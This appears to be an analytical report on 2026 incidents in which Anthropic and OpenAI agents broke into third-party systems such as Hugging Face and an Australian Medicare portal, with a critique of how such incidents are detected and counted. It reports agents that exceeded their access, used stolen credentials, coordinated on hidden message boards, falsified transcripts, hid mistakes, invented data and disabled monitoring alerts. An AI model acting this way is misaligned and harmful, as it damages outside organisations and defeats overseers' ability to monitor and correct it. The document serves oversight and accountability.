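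Anthropic therefore ran experiments. The most informative used a method it calls resampling, in which researchers restart a model from a chosen point in an old transcript, edit the evidence it sees, and check whether it acts differently. They restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the malicious package and gave it stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which it acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead anyway stayed at about 45%. If believing it was in a simulation had allowed the model to act, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

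In a second test, researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems in only three places, about 1% of its actions. It could evidently recognise such evidence, but something about being in the middle of the task led it to interpret the results differently. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and pairs it with recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when doing so could cause harm.

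The July explanation was partly right. When researchers added a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, Mythos 5 never published the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to do so. Since strong evidence alone had not stopped it, this fits a model that has some aversion to real harm but applies a very convenient standard of proof for whether the harm is real.

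Permission was the deciding factor for Opus 4.7. The model had already identified the company as real, and a domain record showing that the business was several years old made almost no difference. It continued to act against the company's site in 67% of replays with the record and 69% without it. A banner on the site saying that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and most of those cases were harmless reading of pages. A direct note from the operator reduced it to zero.

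The research model looks worse than it did in July, when it was the one that had stopped when it recognised a real company. Researchers replayed that moment many times, letting the model take up to ten further actions, and it backed off in only 5.5% of the replays. Anthropic acknowledges that the model might still have stopped later, but the good behaviour in the original transcript looks largely like luck. This removes the best example of July's tentative pattern of newer models responding better. The January incident also weakens that pattern, because the oldest of the four models tried eight times to quit.

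These experiments have weaknesses. Each replay starts from a transcript in which the model has already taken some wrong steps, another Claude model often simulates the internet, and language models grade most of the results. Anthropic also used tools that try to read a model's internal state. It found faint signs that Mythos 5 was less sure it was in a simulation than it claimed, but considers them inconclusive on their own. A search of the training data found no single root cause. The company now thinks it was a mistake to drop from Mythos 5's final version a few training exercises that taught models to accept failure when a task was impossible.

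It has not yet studied the January run at the same depth. The Opus 4.6 checkpoint never described its surroundings as simulated. It treated the machines it attacked as part of the exercise in 87% of its reasoning passages, and considered that they might belong to someone unconnected in 1%. When researchers later asked whether it had permission, it said yes every time. Taken at face value, this suggests an honest mistake, as the other incidents also seemed to be in July.

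The new explanation is more damaging to Anthropic than the old one because it puts part of the fault in products the company sells. That makes it more believable as an admission. But Anthropic designed the experiments, ran them and chose what to report, and outsiders can check the explanation against a transcript only for Mythos 5.

### METR's investigation

METR is supposed to fill this gap. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents and lets employees share confidential information with the investigators. Both sides can extend the initial eight weeks, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. Infosecurity Magazine notes that the company announced the agreement a day after the Financial Times revealed that it was withholding Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. The arrangement had already proved useful by then, since Anthropic found the January incident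 only because it was preparing transcripts for METR.

If the eight weeks began with the announcement, they ended in early November. METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December 2026. It has published two other reviews of Anthropic's work, which are easy to confuse with the investigation. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from an internal version of a report Anthropic wrote in August, and Anthropic could veto publication. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November. METR had much more access for this second review, but it examined how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* confirms that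 the second review is separate from the inquiry into the break-ins.

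## The Hugging Face intrusion: signs recorded but not understood

Nobody at Anthropic knew of its break-ins until the company searched its transcripts. OpenAI staff noticed some of their agents misbehaving about six weeks before those agents broke into Hugging Face. A month after first noticing this, they traced an alert to ExploitGym, the test that would lead to the intrusion, and let the run continue.

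ExploitGym measures whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. OpenAI used it to test GPT-5.6 Sol, a model it sells, and an internal research model it did not intend to release. The research model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face intrusion. OpenAI says in its 26 August technical report that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories between 11 and 13 July.

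### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

The agents worked in sealed environments, and OpenAI meant most of them to work alone. But they shared a server from which they could install software packages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that was missing a file left a note on this server asking others to upload it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. Agents also found a way to reach the internet through the server.

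| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team observed an agent using the message board, and some forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged scanning of the research network, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package server as a message board and a stepping stone | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
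| 4–5 July | The server failed under heavy agent traffic, and responders found signs of an intruder with administrator control | They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement |
| 7 July | | Evaluations resumed |
| 19 July | The monitoring tool flagged unusual activity linked to the server's accounts | They stopped the ExploitGym runs and investigated |

Agents had a new message board running within a day of the restart. On 10 July, one of them found login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and by the next day agents were inside the company's systems. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

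The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's infrastructure. While investigating it, responders found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had stored with an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July and learned that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server during its own investigation. Each company had held part of the evidence for days, but they recognised the connection only when they compared records.

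### Who knew what

OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post published with the technical report, that the message board's existence was not apparent to the leaders responsible for handling the July outage. Yet a team had seen the board in use in late May, and on-call responders had identified it eight days before the outage response began. OpenAI has not explained why this knowledge did not reach those leaders. In August, it was still reviewing how its staff had responded.

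A likely reason is that each group saw a different kind of problem. Researchers see an agent that passes notes as a model cheating on its task, which happens often, while security staff see a server with an unknown administrator as a breach. OpenAI acknowledges that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into its usual categories of safety and security incidents, and that recognising such behaviour can require several specialist teams.

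In the July repair, responders blocked the known route to administrator control, removed the exposed credentials and told the software's developer about the flaw. This usually works against an outsider, but these intruders were OpenAI's own test agents, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of new ones after the repair. Rebuilding the server erased the messages but did not change the research model's tendency to leave them. The model had been in training while the first board was running, and OpenAI believes that training had rewarded this kind of improvised communication.

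The transcripts contained clearer evidence than the server alerts. In their written reasoning, agents called themselves a "swarm" and acknowledged that Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI had automated monitors checking the reasoning of many models in training and of most of its internal coding agents, but it did not run them on these evaluations. As a result, the only evidence staff saw in time was harder to interpret.

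Sensitivity therefore depends on people as well as software:

*sensitivity = chance that a tool flags the incident × chance that staff recognise a flagged incident*

If a tool flags 90% of incidents and staff recognise a third of those, the combined sensitivity is 30%. A tool that flagged every incident would raise it to only 33%, whereas staff who recognised two thirds of the incidents flagged by the original tool would double it to 60%.

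The discovery date also becomes ambiguous. One could date OpenAI's discovery of the message board to late May, two weeks after the first note, or to 20 July, ten weeks after it, when the company understood where the activity had led. A company that records only the later date will appear to have had no warning.

### How plain were the signs?

The table above makes the intrusion look easy to foresee, partly because it leaves out every alert that was not followed by an intrusion. People also tend to overestimate how predictable an event was once they know its outcome, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Doctors who review old patient records face the same problem.

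Suppose OpenAI's staff handled 400 alerts between late May and mid-July, and four of them were connected to this incident. Someone reading about the incident afterwards sees only those four, but a responder opening one of the 400 at random would have had a 1% chance of picking one of them. OpenAI has not published the real numbers, so outsiders can't tell how far these signals stood out from the rest.

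The late-May sighting was easy to underrate, since models often cheat in training and the first note only asked for a missing file. The decision on 27 June is harder to excuse. By then, responders had investigated the alert and knew that a test run was using a shared server to move through the research network. That was enough to show that the run had gone beyond its limits, whether or not they could foresee an attack on Hugging Face. By 5 July, they also had evidence that an intruder had taken control of the server. They had blocked the route the intruder used, which gave them some reason to think the danger was over, but restarting the same tests two days later was still a considerable risk.

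OpenAI published two accounts on the same day that judge the early signals differently. In its technical report, OpenAI says that some of them "could have triggered an earlier response", which means only that one was possible. In its post, OpenAI says they "should have", which is an admission of a mistake. The post's wording is fairer for 27 June, because what the responders knew that day is enough to justify it.

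OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved those monitors using what it learned from the incident. Like Anthropic's search, which recovered four incidents the company already knew about, this test provides little evidence of how well the monitors would catch an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour.

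A timely alert is of little use if the people who receive it let the run continue, as they did in June. OpenAI now expects responders to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. This change is sensible because responders do not have to predict what the agents will do next. It would have stopped the June run if someone had classed the alert as severe, though that judgement looks easier in hindsight.

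### Six days at OpenAI

On 25 July, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he had asked OpenAI to release the details of the attack for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Four days later, OpenAI (2026) announced an outside assessment by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety research organisation. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

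They found that about 1,200 agents had used the new message board by 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. A search of the transcripts found only between three and six agents that considered telling a person, and none of them followed through.

OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July, which excludes the late-May sighting. The period includes the June alert, but the agreed questions did not cover OpenAI's response to the incident. The investigators also saw only one transcript from before the server was rebuilt, so no outsider has published a check of OpenAI's account of its warning signs.

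The investigators tested how complete their evidence was. On their first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen of the messages concerned Hugging Face, and they traced only three of those. With so small a sample, the true share of traceable Hugging Face messages could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI repeated the test on about 300 messages that clearly concerned the attack and traced 25% of them, which narrows the range to about 20% to 30%. Allowing for some missed matches, OpenAI estimated that the selected set contained roughly 30% of the agent activity.

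OpenAI then searched more simply, for any ExploitGym transcript that mentioned the board, which brought the total to about 1,300. This time, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 random messages and the likely author of six more. METR concludes that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The test worked because the board was a record separate from the transcripts and from OpenAI's method of choosing them. Anthropic has not described a comparable check on its search of 481 million transcripts.

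The missing transcripts affected the totals and also left the investigators unsure, after the second visit, how sophisticated the agents' cooperation was. They worked out how the larger joint projects had developed only after they received the fuller set.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it played down a deceptive act partly because other agents had approved it. The investigators saw no sign that it lied to them, but they are not confident they would have noticed. They expect that other errors remain.

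This makes the counts more reliable than the explanations. OpenAI says the agents went to Hugging Face to find solutions to their tasks. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. GPT-5.6 Sol labeled the main motive of each agent in a sample of 100. It labeled about 60 as trying to learn about the scorer and about 30 as looking for solutions or other agents' transcripts. The investigators had no time to check these labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to separate. Anthropic has already had to withdraw one explanation based on its models' written reasoning, so neither account of the motive is very reliable.

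METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR says the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. METR admits that it considered whether a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some editing and redaction decisions. It stands by its findings and published some that OpenAI's report lacks.

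### One incident or 700?

The total for the same three days varies widely depending on what is counted. The attack involved one main victim, two models, 41 servers and about 700 agents. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports about 17,600 recovered agent actions.

Even the figure of 700 depends on how participation is defined. GPT-5.6 Sol counted an agent as a participant if it attacked Hugging Face or did something that clearly served the attack, such as looking for exposed credentials. An agent that searched for a password and found nothing could therefore count the same as one that took over a server.

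The Hugging Face intrusion counts as one incident when measuring how often something goes wrong. The agents shared passwords, tools and instructions on the same message board, and hundreds joined only after others had found a way in. If OpenAI had removed the board on 10 July, most of the 700 agents would probably never have touched Hugging Face. Anthropic's three incidents count separately because Claude broke into three organisations in separate tests, without such coordination.

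The agents' decisions are still evidence of how the models behave, but the share that joined the attack depends on which agents are counted. The 700 were at most a few per cent of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, but about 58% of those that used the board. Of the 533 that had been active there for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

That last figure is weaker evidence about the models than it looks, because the 533 agents influenced one another. Survey statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of observations by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the size of the group and *ρ* is the correlation between its members. With an assumed correlation of just 0.1, 533 agents provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and with perfect correlation only as much as one. A second message board, started by different agents, might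 have developed quite differently.

The Hugging Face attack counts as one incident, but one may be too low a count for the whole episode. In June, agents took administrator control of OpenAI's package server. Between 13 and 19 July, they attacked OpenAI's own systems, in activity the company says was not part of the chain of events that led to the Hugging Face breach. Both meet a reasonable threshold for a separate incident, which would bring the total to three. A stricter reviewer could add 26 May, when agents used other people's exposed credentials to write to Hugging Face during unrelated training work. OpenAI's later searches found further incidents.

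### Records that the agents could alter

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of at least 96 of the transcripts, about 7% of the total. Its earlier searches for deception had missed this, and the search that found it still missed some cases. OpenAI says that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. The two statements may refer to different copies of the logs or to different attempts. But OpenAI supplied the transcripts that METR read, so at least some of the records OpenAI gave investigators contained false entries.

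The cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. That is reassuring about those cases, but reviewers are most likely to find the clumsy ones. Reading more transcripts with a better scanner would not solve this problem, because a sufficiently good falsification leaves nothing in the transcript to find. Planting test cases would not solve it either, because they test how well a reviewer reads a record, not whether the record is true.

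The message board has a similar weakness. METR used a copy that OpenAI made on 20 July, a day after agents had gained control of machines connected to the server. METR thinks it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any way that mattered, but cannot rule this out.

An audit of an AI system therefore needs some records that the system cannot alter. The affected organisation's records are an obvious place to start. Hugging Face's records helped establish that OpenAI's agents were responsible. They also indicate that the intrusion ended on 13 July, which agrees with METR's reading of the transcripts. To hide its actions, an agent would have had to change both companies' records consistently.

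But the agents also gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's systems, so a victim's logs are not automatically safe. The better protection is to copy each log entry, as it is written, to a separate machine where the monitored system can add entries but not change or delete them. That copy would still contain only what the logging software captured, so investigators would also need the victim's account of what happened on its systems. They have to ask for it early, because organisations delete their logs on their own schedules and some victims will not know that anything happened until an investigator contacts them.

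## OpenAI's growing count, and what outsiders found

While OpenAI's investigators traced the Hugging Face intrusion through the company's logs, they kept finding other incidents. By November 2026, at least eight different totals were in circulation, from four to tens of thousands. Few totals contradict each other, because hardly any two are counts of the same thing.

| Made public | Total | What it counts |
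|---|---|---|
| 28 July | Four, plus "a few" | Accounts on outside services that agents entered |
| 16 September | Six | Cases of misbehaviour that OpenAI chose to describe |
| 25 September | Roughly two dozen | Incidents OpenAI had found by mid-September, by one person's estimate |
| 25 September | More than 15 | OpenAI incidents that anyone had made public since July |
| 26 September | Tens of thousands | Cases under investigation at OpenAI and Anthropic together |
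| 1 October | More than 100 | Organisations that OpenAI had notified |
| 16 October | 19 | Cases on OpenAI's disclosure page |
| November | 80 | Incidents alleged by the state of California |

### From a few accounts to two dozen incidents

The July figure came from OpenAI itself. Agents had entered four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face attack, and "a few accounts" during other evaluations, using login credentials that people had left exposed online. They relayed traffic through one of the four, stored data in another and only read what was in the other two.

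OpenAI sorted its findings into three levels. The highest was a break-in to a whole platform, and OpenAI had found nothing comparable to the one at Hugging Face. The middle level was entry to single accounts. At the lowest level, agents had used public services, such as text-sharing and screenshot sites, without breaking into anything. OpenAI gave no number for the lowest level. The July count therefore covers only the middle level.

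On 31 July, Reuters reported that the same investigation had found other escapes from containment. One source described them as limited and believed that no agent had left OpenAI's network. A count of outside accounts would omit such escapes, however carefully OpenAI searched. Reuters could not establish how many there were, and OpenAI and outside experts were still examining logs from earlier in the year.

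The next estimate was much larger. An unnamed person briefed on the matter told Reuters (*OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*) that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents by mid-September, and that the number was still rising. This count covered agents acting in "undesirable ways", a far lower threshold than entering someone's account. It rests on that one source, and nobody has published the list of incidents. The rise since July reflects a wider definition and seven more weeks of searching, so it is not evidence that the agents were getting worse.

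The count may also have risen partly because OpenAI was late to start looking for other incidents. Reuters reported earlier that OpenAI's lawyers discouraged the Hugging Face investigators from extending their work to other incidents, which OpenAI denies. If the report is right, coverage was low in the summer because the lawyers had discouraged a wider search. OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing which records it had searched by which date. It has said only that the review will take months and that it is dealing with the most severe cases first.

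### The six cases of 16 September

OpenAI published its first list of separate cases on 16 September, together with a procedure for publishing more. *OpenAI discloses six new AI safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes the cases. Two involve the summaries that an agent writes for itself during a long task so it can continue once its earlier text no longer fits in memory. In one, an unreleased model put instructions in its summaries to ignore messages from the developer. In the other, models left instructions for their later selves to hide mistakes and make up missing data during the training of GPT-5.6 Sol.

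In a third case, a model searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for exposed API keys, which are passcodes that let software use an online service. It couldn't get the earnings figures it was looking for, so it made them up. Models also uploaded files to public hosting sites without asking, and a group of cooperating agents did the same with a workbook, although their instructions limited them to local files. The sixth case was a message board on OpenAI's internal package server. It appears to be the board that agents started in May, which OpenAI had already described in its August technical report, so only five of the "six new incidents" may be new.

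OpenAI was looking for unexpected or concerning behaviour, so a lie in an internal summary qualifies for this list even if it harmed nobody outside the company.

A single case can also be very large, but it still adds only one to the total. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting Framework* reports that the notes about hiding mistakes turned up in roughly 2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's internal summaries, while the case of the ignored developer involved 27 summaries. If the training had produced 500,000 summaries, an invented figure, 2% would be 10,000. Free Press Journal also says OpenAI cautioned that the six cases do not measure how often its models misbehave.

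According to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*, OpenAI discovered at least three of the six incidents on 25 May, another on 9 July and another on 9 August. So it knew of at least four before agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July, and did not learn of them through the review that followed the attack. OpenAI had not told the public about these four as separate incidents, and it took 114 days to do so for the May cases. In the formula for a published count, the factor that changed in September was the share of known incidents that the company disclosed.

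### The Medicare portal, by its dates

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government portal holding data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and reported it to the government on 10 September. The public found out on 23 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about it at the United Nations in New York.

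The public disclosure came 97 days after the event. The break-in went unnoticed in OpenAI's records for six to eleven weeks, depending on when in August someone found it. A better monitor would have shortened this delay, but not the two that followed. OpenAI took between 10 and 40 days to tell the government, and the public found out 13 days after that.

Besides the dates of occurrence, discovery and disclosure, this case needs a fourth date, when the victim learned of the incident. Reuters reports that OpenAI sent its notice to a general government inbox, and that Albanese told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that this was unacceptable. His objection was reasonable, because OpenAI sent the email on 10 September, but someone able to act on it may have read it later.

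OpenAI did not include the Medicare break-in in the six cases it published on 16 September, although it had written to the Australian government six days earlier. Reuters included the break-in in the 15 or more public incidents it counted on 25 September, but it may or may not be one of the two dozen.

### Government websites and the nineteen cases

On 25 September, OpenAI said its models had accessed information on the websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau during research and training, but that it had found no unauthorised access or security breach. The same day, it said agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, whose data it uses in training after removing names and other identifying details. Transluce, a nonprofit AI research group, separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a civil rights website of the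 US Department of Education.

People could reasonably disagree about how to count all three. OpenAI says the first involved no breach. The leak could be counted as one incident or 53, and the third is a failed attempt, which some incident lists would leave out. Reuters' figure of more than 15 public cases includes incidents "of varying levels of severity", from spam-like messages on websites to the Hugging Face attack.

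Subtracting those 15 from the two dozen leaves about nine unpublished incidents, but only if all 15 were on OpenAI's own list. Some of them came from outside researchers and may not have been on it, in which case the number of unpublished incidents would be higher.

OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 cases by 16 October, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI had added four that week and rated two of them critical. In one, a model kept trying until it got past the access controls of a government statistics site and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In the other, a model looking up public data ended up changing live internal systems. In a third case, on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it and spent money from it. OpenAI discovered the payment in September.

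All four happened in June, and OpenAI did not learn of three of them until August or September. Unlike most of the September six, these are true findings of a retrospective review. They also help explain why live checks are a poor substitute for one. In the hospital data case, an automated grader (a model that marks other models' work) scored some of the responses as correct and others as incorrect, but did not consistently flag how the agent had got the data.

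The incidents published on the page went from fabricated figures in September to critical break-ins in October, probably because OpenAI's procedure puts complex cases involving third parties on a slower track. Serious incidents usually have victims, so they will tend to appear last. Someone following the page over those months might have concluded from the order alone that the agents were getting more dangerous.

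Forlini dates the earliest case to January, while Fried and Sabin date the earliest of the September six to October 2025. One of those six combines an upload in October with another in January, which may explain the difference.

Most of the 19 cases date from May or June. Agents may have misbehaved more in those months, when OpenAI was training models with access to the live internet. It has since blocked that access and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation traffic. But the Hugging Face investigation also gave staff a reason to search that period hardest. Outsiders don't know how many runs took place each month or how thoroughly anyone searched them, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

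The newest case on the page, in which a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of what it had found, dates from 6 October and was public within ten days. A few days later, OpenAI described agents that had weakened an internal monitoring system and turned off its alerts, according to *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior* (Ghaffary, 2026). An incident like that adds one to the count but can also leave later incidents uncounted, because a disabled monitor doesn't flag them. Reviewers would have to search the logs for that period again.

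### Organisations notified and incidents alleged

OpenAI had notified "dozens" of third parties by 25 September. Within a week the figure was more than 100 organisations, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). This is a count of recipients, which can differ from the number of incidents because one incident can affect many organisations, as the Hugging Face attack did, and several incidents can affect the same one. A company can also send a notice as a precaution, so some of the 100 may not have suffered a break-in. The increase that week reflects how fast OpenAI was sending notices.

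California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That total is about four times the number on OpenAI's page in mid-October. The two totals are comparable only if they use the same unit and threshold, so the difference of 61 does not show that OpenAI was hiding incidents. As the plaintiff, California has an interest in defining incidents broadly, while OpenAI has an interest in defining them narrowly.

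### "Tens of thousands"

Axios reported the largest number on 26 September. According to Mother Jones' account of the report, OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which advanced models had bypassed monitors and guardrails. Axios' sources said that most of the results were not public and that the companies knew of no tangible harm from them.

The figure covers two companies. Most of what it counts is either tests in which researchers deliberately provoke a model or attempts that failed. A small remainder are real events like those on OpenAI's page.

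Provoked cases add up quickly. In Anthropic's simulations, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, which amounts to 123 cases from one model in one experiment. A hundred experiments with similar results would produce more than 12,000 "incidents" without affecting anyone's computer. Developers ought to run such tests, but a company that ran more of them would look worse in this count.

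Failed attempts are harder to dismiss, because an agent that tries a stolen password that no longer works has shown the same disposition as one that gets in. It makes sense to count both in a study of how models behave, but a count of harm to outsiders should include only the successful attempts. The figure "tens of thousands" can't be used for either purpose until someone separates the groups.

The number is still compatible with the smaller ones. If the companies had 30,000 flagged cases and one in a thousand proved to be a real incident outside a test, there would be 30 such incidents. That precision of 0.1% would still be far higher than in the first stage of Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts.

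### The German wiki

Records of what OpenAI's agents had done also existed outside the company's own logs. DseWiki is a largely dormant German-language website about programming that anyone can edit. For about two months from mid-May, AI agents used it as a message board to swap tips on cheating in evaluation tasks, getting around restrictions and hiding their behaviour from human monitors.

The Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers, published the evidence at the start of September. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group attributed more than 15,000 edits to agents, and other counts reach about 18,000 posts. When the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent told the others where to find a backup page.

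The researchers had none of OpenAI's transcripts. They found the site by searching the internet, according to The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki*. A wiki keeps a public history of its edits, including edits that are later removed, so this was also a retrospective log review, but of somebody else's log. Because so few people still used the site, the messages were much easier to spot than they would have been on a busy wiki.

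The evidence was weakest on whether the accounts belonged to OpenAI. Roughly half had names that referred to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", but anyone can choose such a name. OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that its agents had turned wiki sites into message boards (Reuters, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, 2026).

### Undetected or undisclosed?

OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki activity for weeks, although at first the incident looks like another that a company missed and outsiders caught. The Nightingale researchers noticed that the agents stopped abruptly after visitors connected to OpenAI web addresses came to the site. On its own, this is suggestive at best, since OpenAI was also halting test runs in July because of Hugging Face. But unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about the wiki activity for weeks and that executives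 had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI has denied that its lawyers applied such pressure.

In a statement printed in full in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI says that before the Hugging Face attack it had seen early signs of agents using the internet in unintended ways and had described them in research publications. It considered the wiki incident "an instance of misalignment similar to the ones we'd shared", so it saw no need to report it separately. The statement doesn't give the date the company found out about the incident.

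This has some logic. OpenAI had treated misalignment as a research question, to be written up by type of behaviour, and break-ins as security incidents, to be announced one by one. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* accepts that the distinction is real, since the Hugging Face incident had security consequences for a third party and the wiki incident looked to OpenAI like a research finding.

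The wiki's owner and moderators spent part of June deleting messages that OpenAI's agents had posted. They cannot learn whose agents were responsible from a research paper that only describes the general behaviour, and nobody can use such a paper to count incidents. If a company reports that its models sometimes leave notes for each other, readers cannot tell whether this happened on one site or on fifty. The wiki was an incident under any threshold that includes thousands of unauthorised changes to someone else's website, and OpenAI now agrees that it has to expand its disclosure practices.

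After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, wrote to OpenAI to ask if it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. The European Commission received a report from OpenAI about the wiki but would not say when.

The wiki and Medicare portal incidents both stayed out of public view all summer, for different reasons. Nobody at OpenAI knew about the portal for at least six weeks, and a better search of the logs would have helped. Once staff had found the wiki, a better search would have added nothing. A published count doesn't show whether the missing incidents were never found or were found and left unpublished. Suppose two companies each have 60 incidents in a year and publish six. One found only six and published them all, so it needs better scanners. The other found 54 and published one in nine, so it needs a rule about what to publish.

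### At least twelve more sites

*OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) describes what other people had found by 9 September, after the wiki report showed them what to look for.

From May to July, agents edited a high school teacher's chemistry wiki nearly 30 times, posting links that other agents could use in their own tasks. They also exchanged more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites, including some about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa. Researcher Kenneth DeGraff found that agents had collected exposed API keys and used them to get data from an FBI crime statistics site. The data was meant for the public, so the agents bypassed a barrier against bots but did not enter a private database.

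The researchers think these agents were a different group from those that attacked Hugging Face, because they had permission to use the web. That permission makes the episode much harder to find in OpenAI's logs than a sandbox escape, since a search for outside connections would match every transcript. Reviewers would have to separate permitted reading from forbidden writing. DeGraff also linked the agents to a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University, which showed them requesting a single news page tens of thousands of times. Each request contained the text of a crime data query, and one included somebody's access key, all visible to anyone who opened the statistics page. In a transcript, these requests would look like an agent fetching a web page, so a filter for uploads and form submissions would probably miss them.

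Outside searches also miss incidents, because they work only where a website publishes a record of its visitors or edits. Outsiders can't see when an agent logs in to a private account or lies in its own summaries. Three of the six cases in OpenAI's September list, the two about summaries and the one about the internal message board, left no trace on the public internet.

It is also unclear whether the twelve sites should count as twelve incidents. If the agents on the text-sharing sites were working on the same tasks as those on the wiki, both groups were arguably part of one long incident, for the same reason that the Hugging Face attack counts as one incident despite involving 700 agents. The use of other people's keys on the FBI site looks more like a separate incident.

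### Estimating what nobody has found

It seems possible to estimate how many incidents are missing from both OpenAI's list and the outsiders' list by using capture–recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and count how many are marked. If the second catch is a fair sample of the lake, the share of marked fish in it should be about the same as in the whole lake.

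For two lists of incidents, let *n*₁ and *n*₂ be the number of cases on each, *m* the number that appear on both, and *N* the unknown total. Then *m*/*n*₂ ≈ *n*₁/*N*, and so

*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

Suppose a company's list has 20 cases, an outside list has 12, and 6 are on both. The company has found half of the outsiders' cases, which suggests that it has found half of all cases and that the total is about 40 (20 × 12 / 6). The two lists together contain 26 different cases, which leaves about 14 that nobody has found. An overlap of six is small, so chance alone makes the estimate uncertain, with a standard formula giving a 95% range of roughly 26 to 53.

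The chance error would be tolerable, but the method's other requirements are not met for OpenAI, so it fails. The most important of these is that a case's presence on one list must not affect its chance of being on the other.

OpenAI and the outside researchers influence each other's lists. When outsiders publish a site, OpenAI can search its logs for that address and add the case to its own list. If the company in the example added four of the outsiders' cases, its list would grow to 24 and the overlap to 10. The estimated total would fall from 40 to about 29 (24 × 12 / 10), and the two lists would seem to cover nearly everything. The overlap can also shrink, because researchers who want to break news have little reason to pursue cases that OpenAI has already published. With the original lists of 20 and 12, an overlap of only 2 would raise the estimate to 120. Both effects probably occur,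 and nobody knows which is stronger.

A list compiled from public reports is even less suitable as the second catch. The security company Manifold keeps a ledger of harmful agent actions across the industry, which contained 59 incidents at the end of October, according to IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?*. The median time from an incident's first action to its disclosure was 70 days. The ledger is useful for studying delays, but it draws partly on OpenAI's published cases, so the overlap between the two can't be used to estimate what both have missed.

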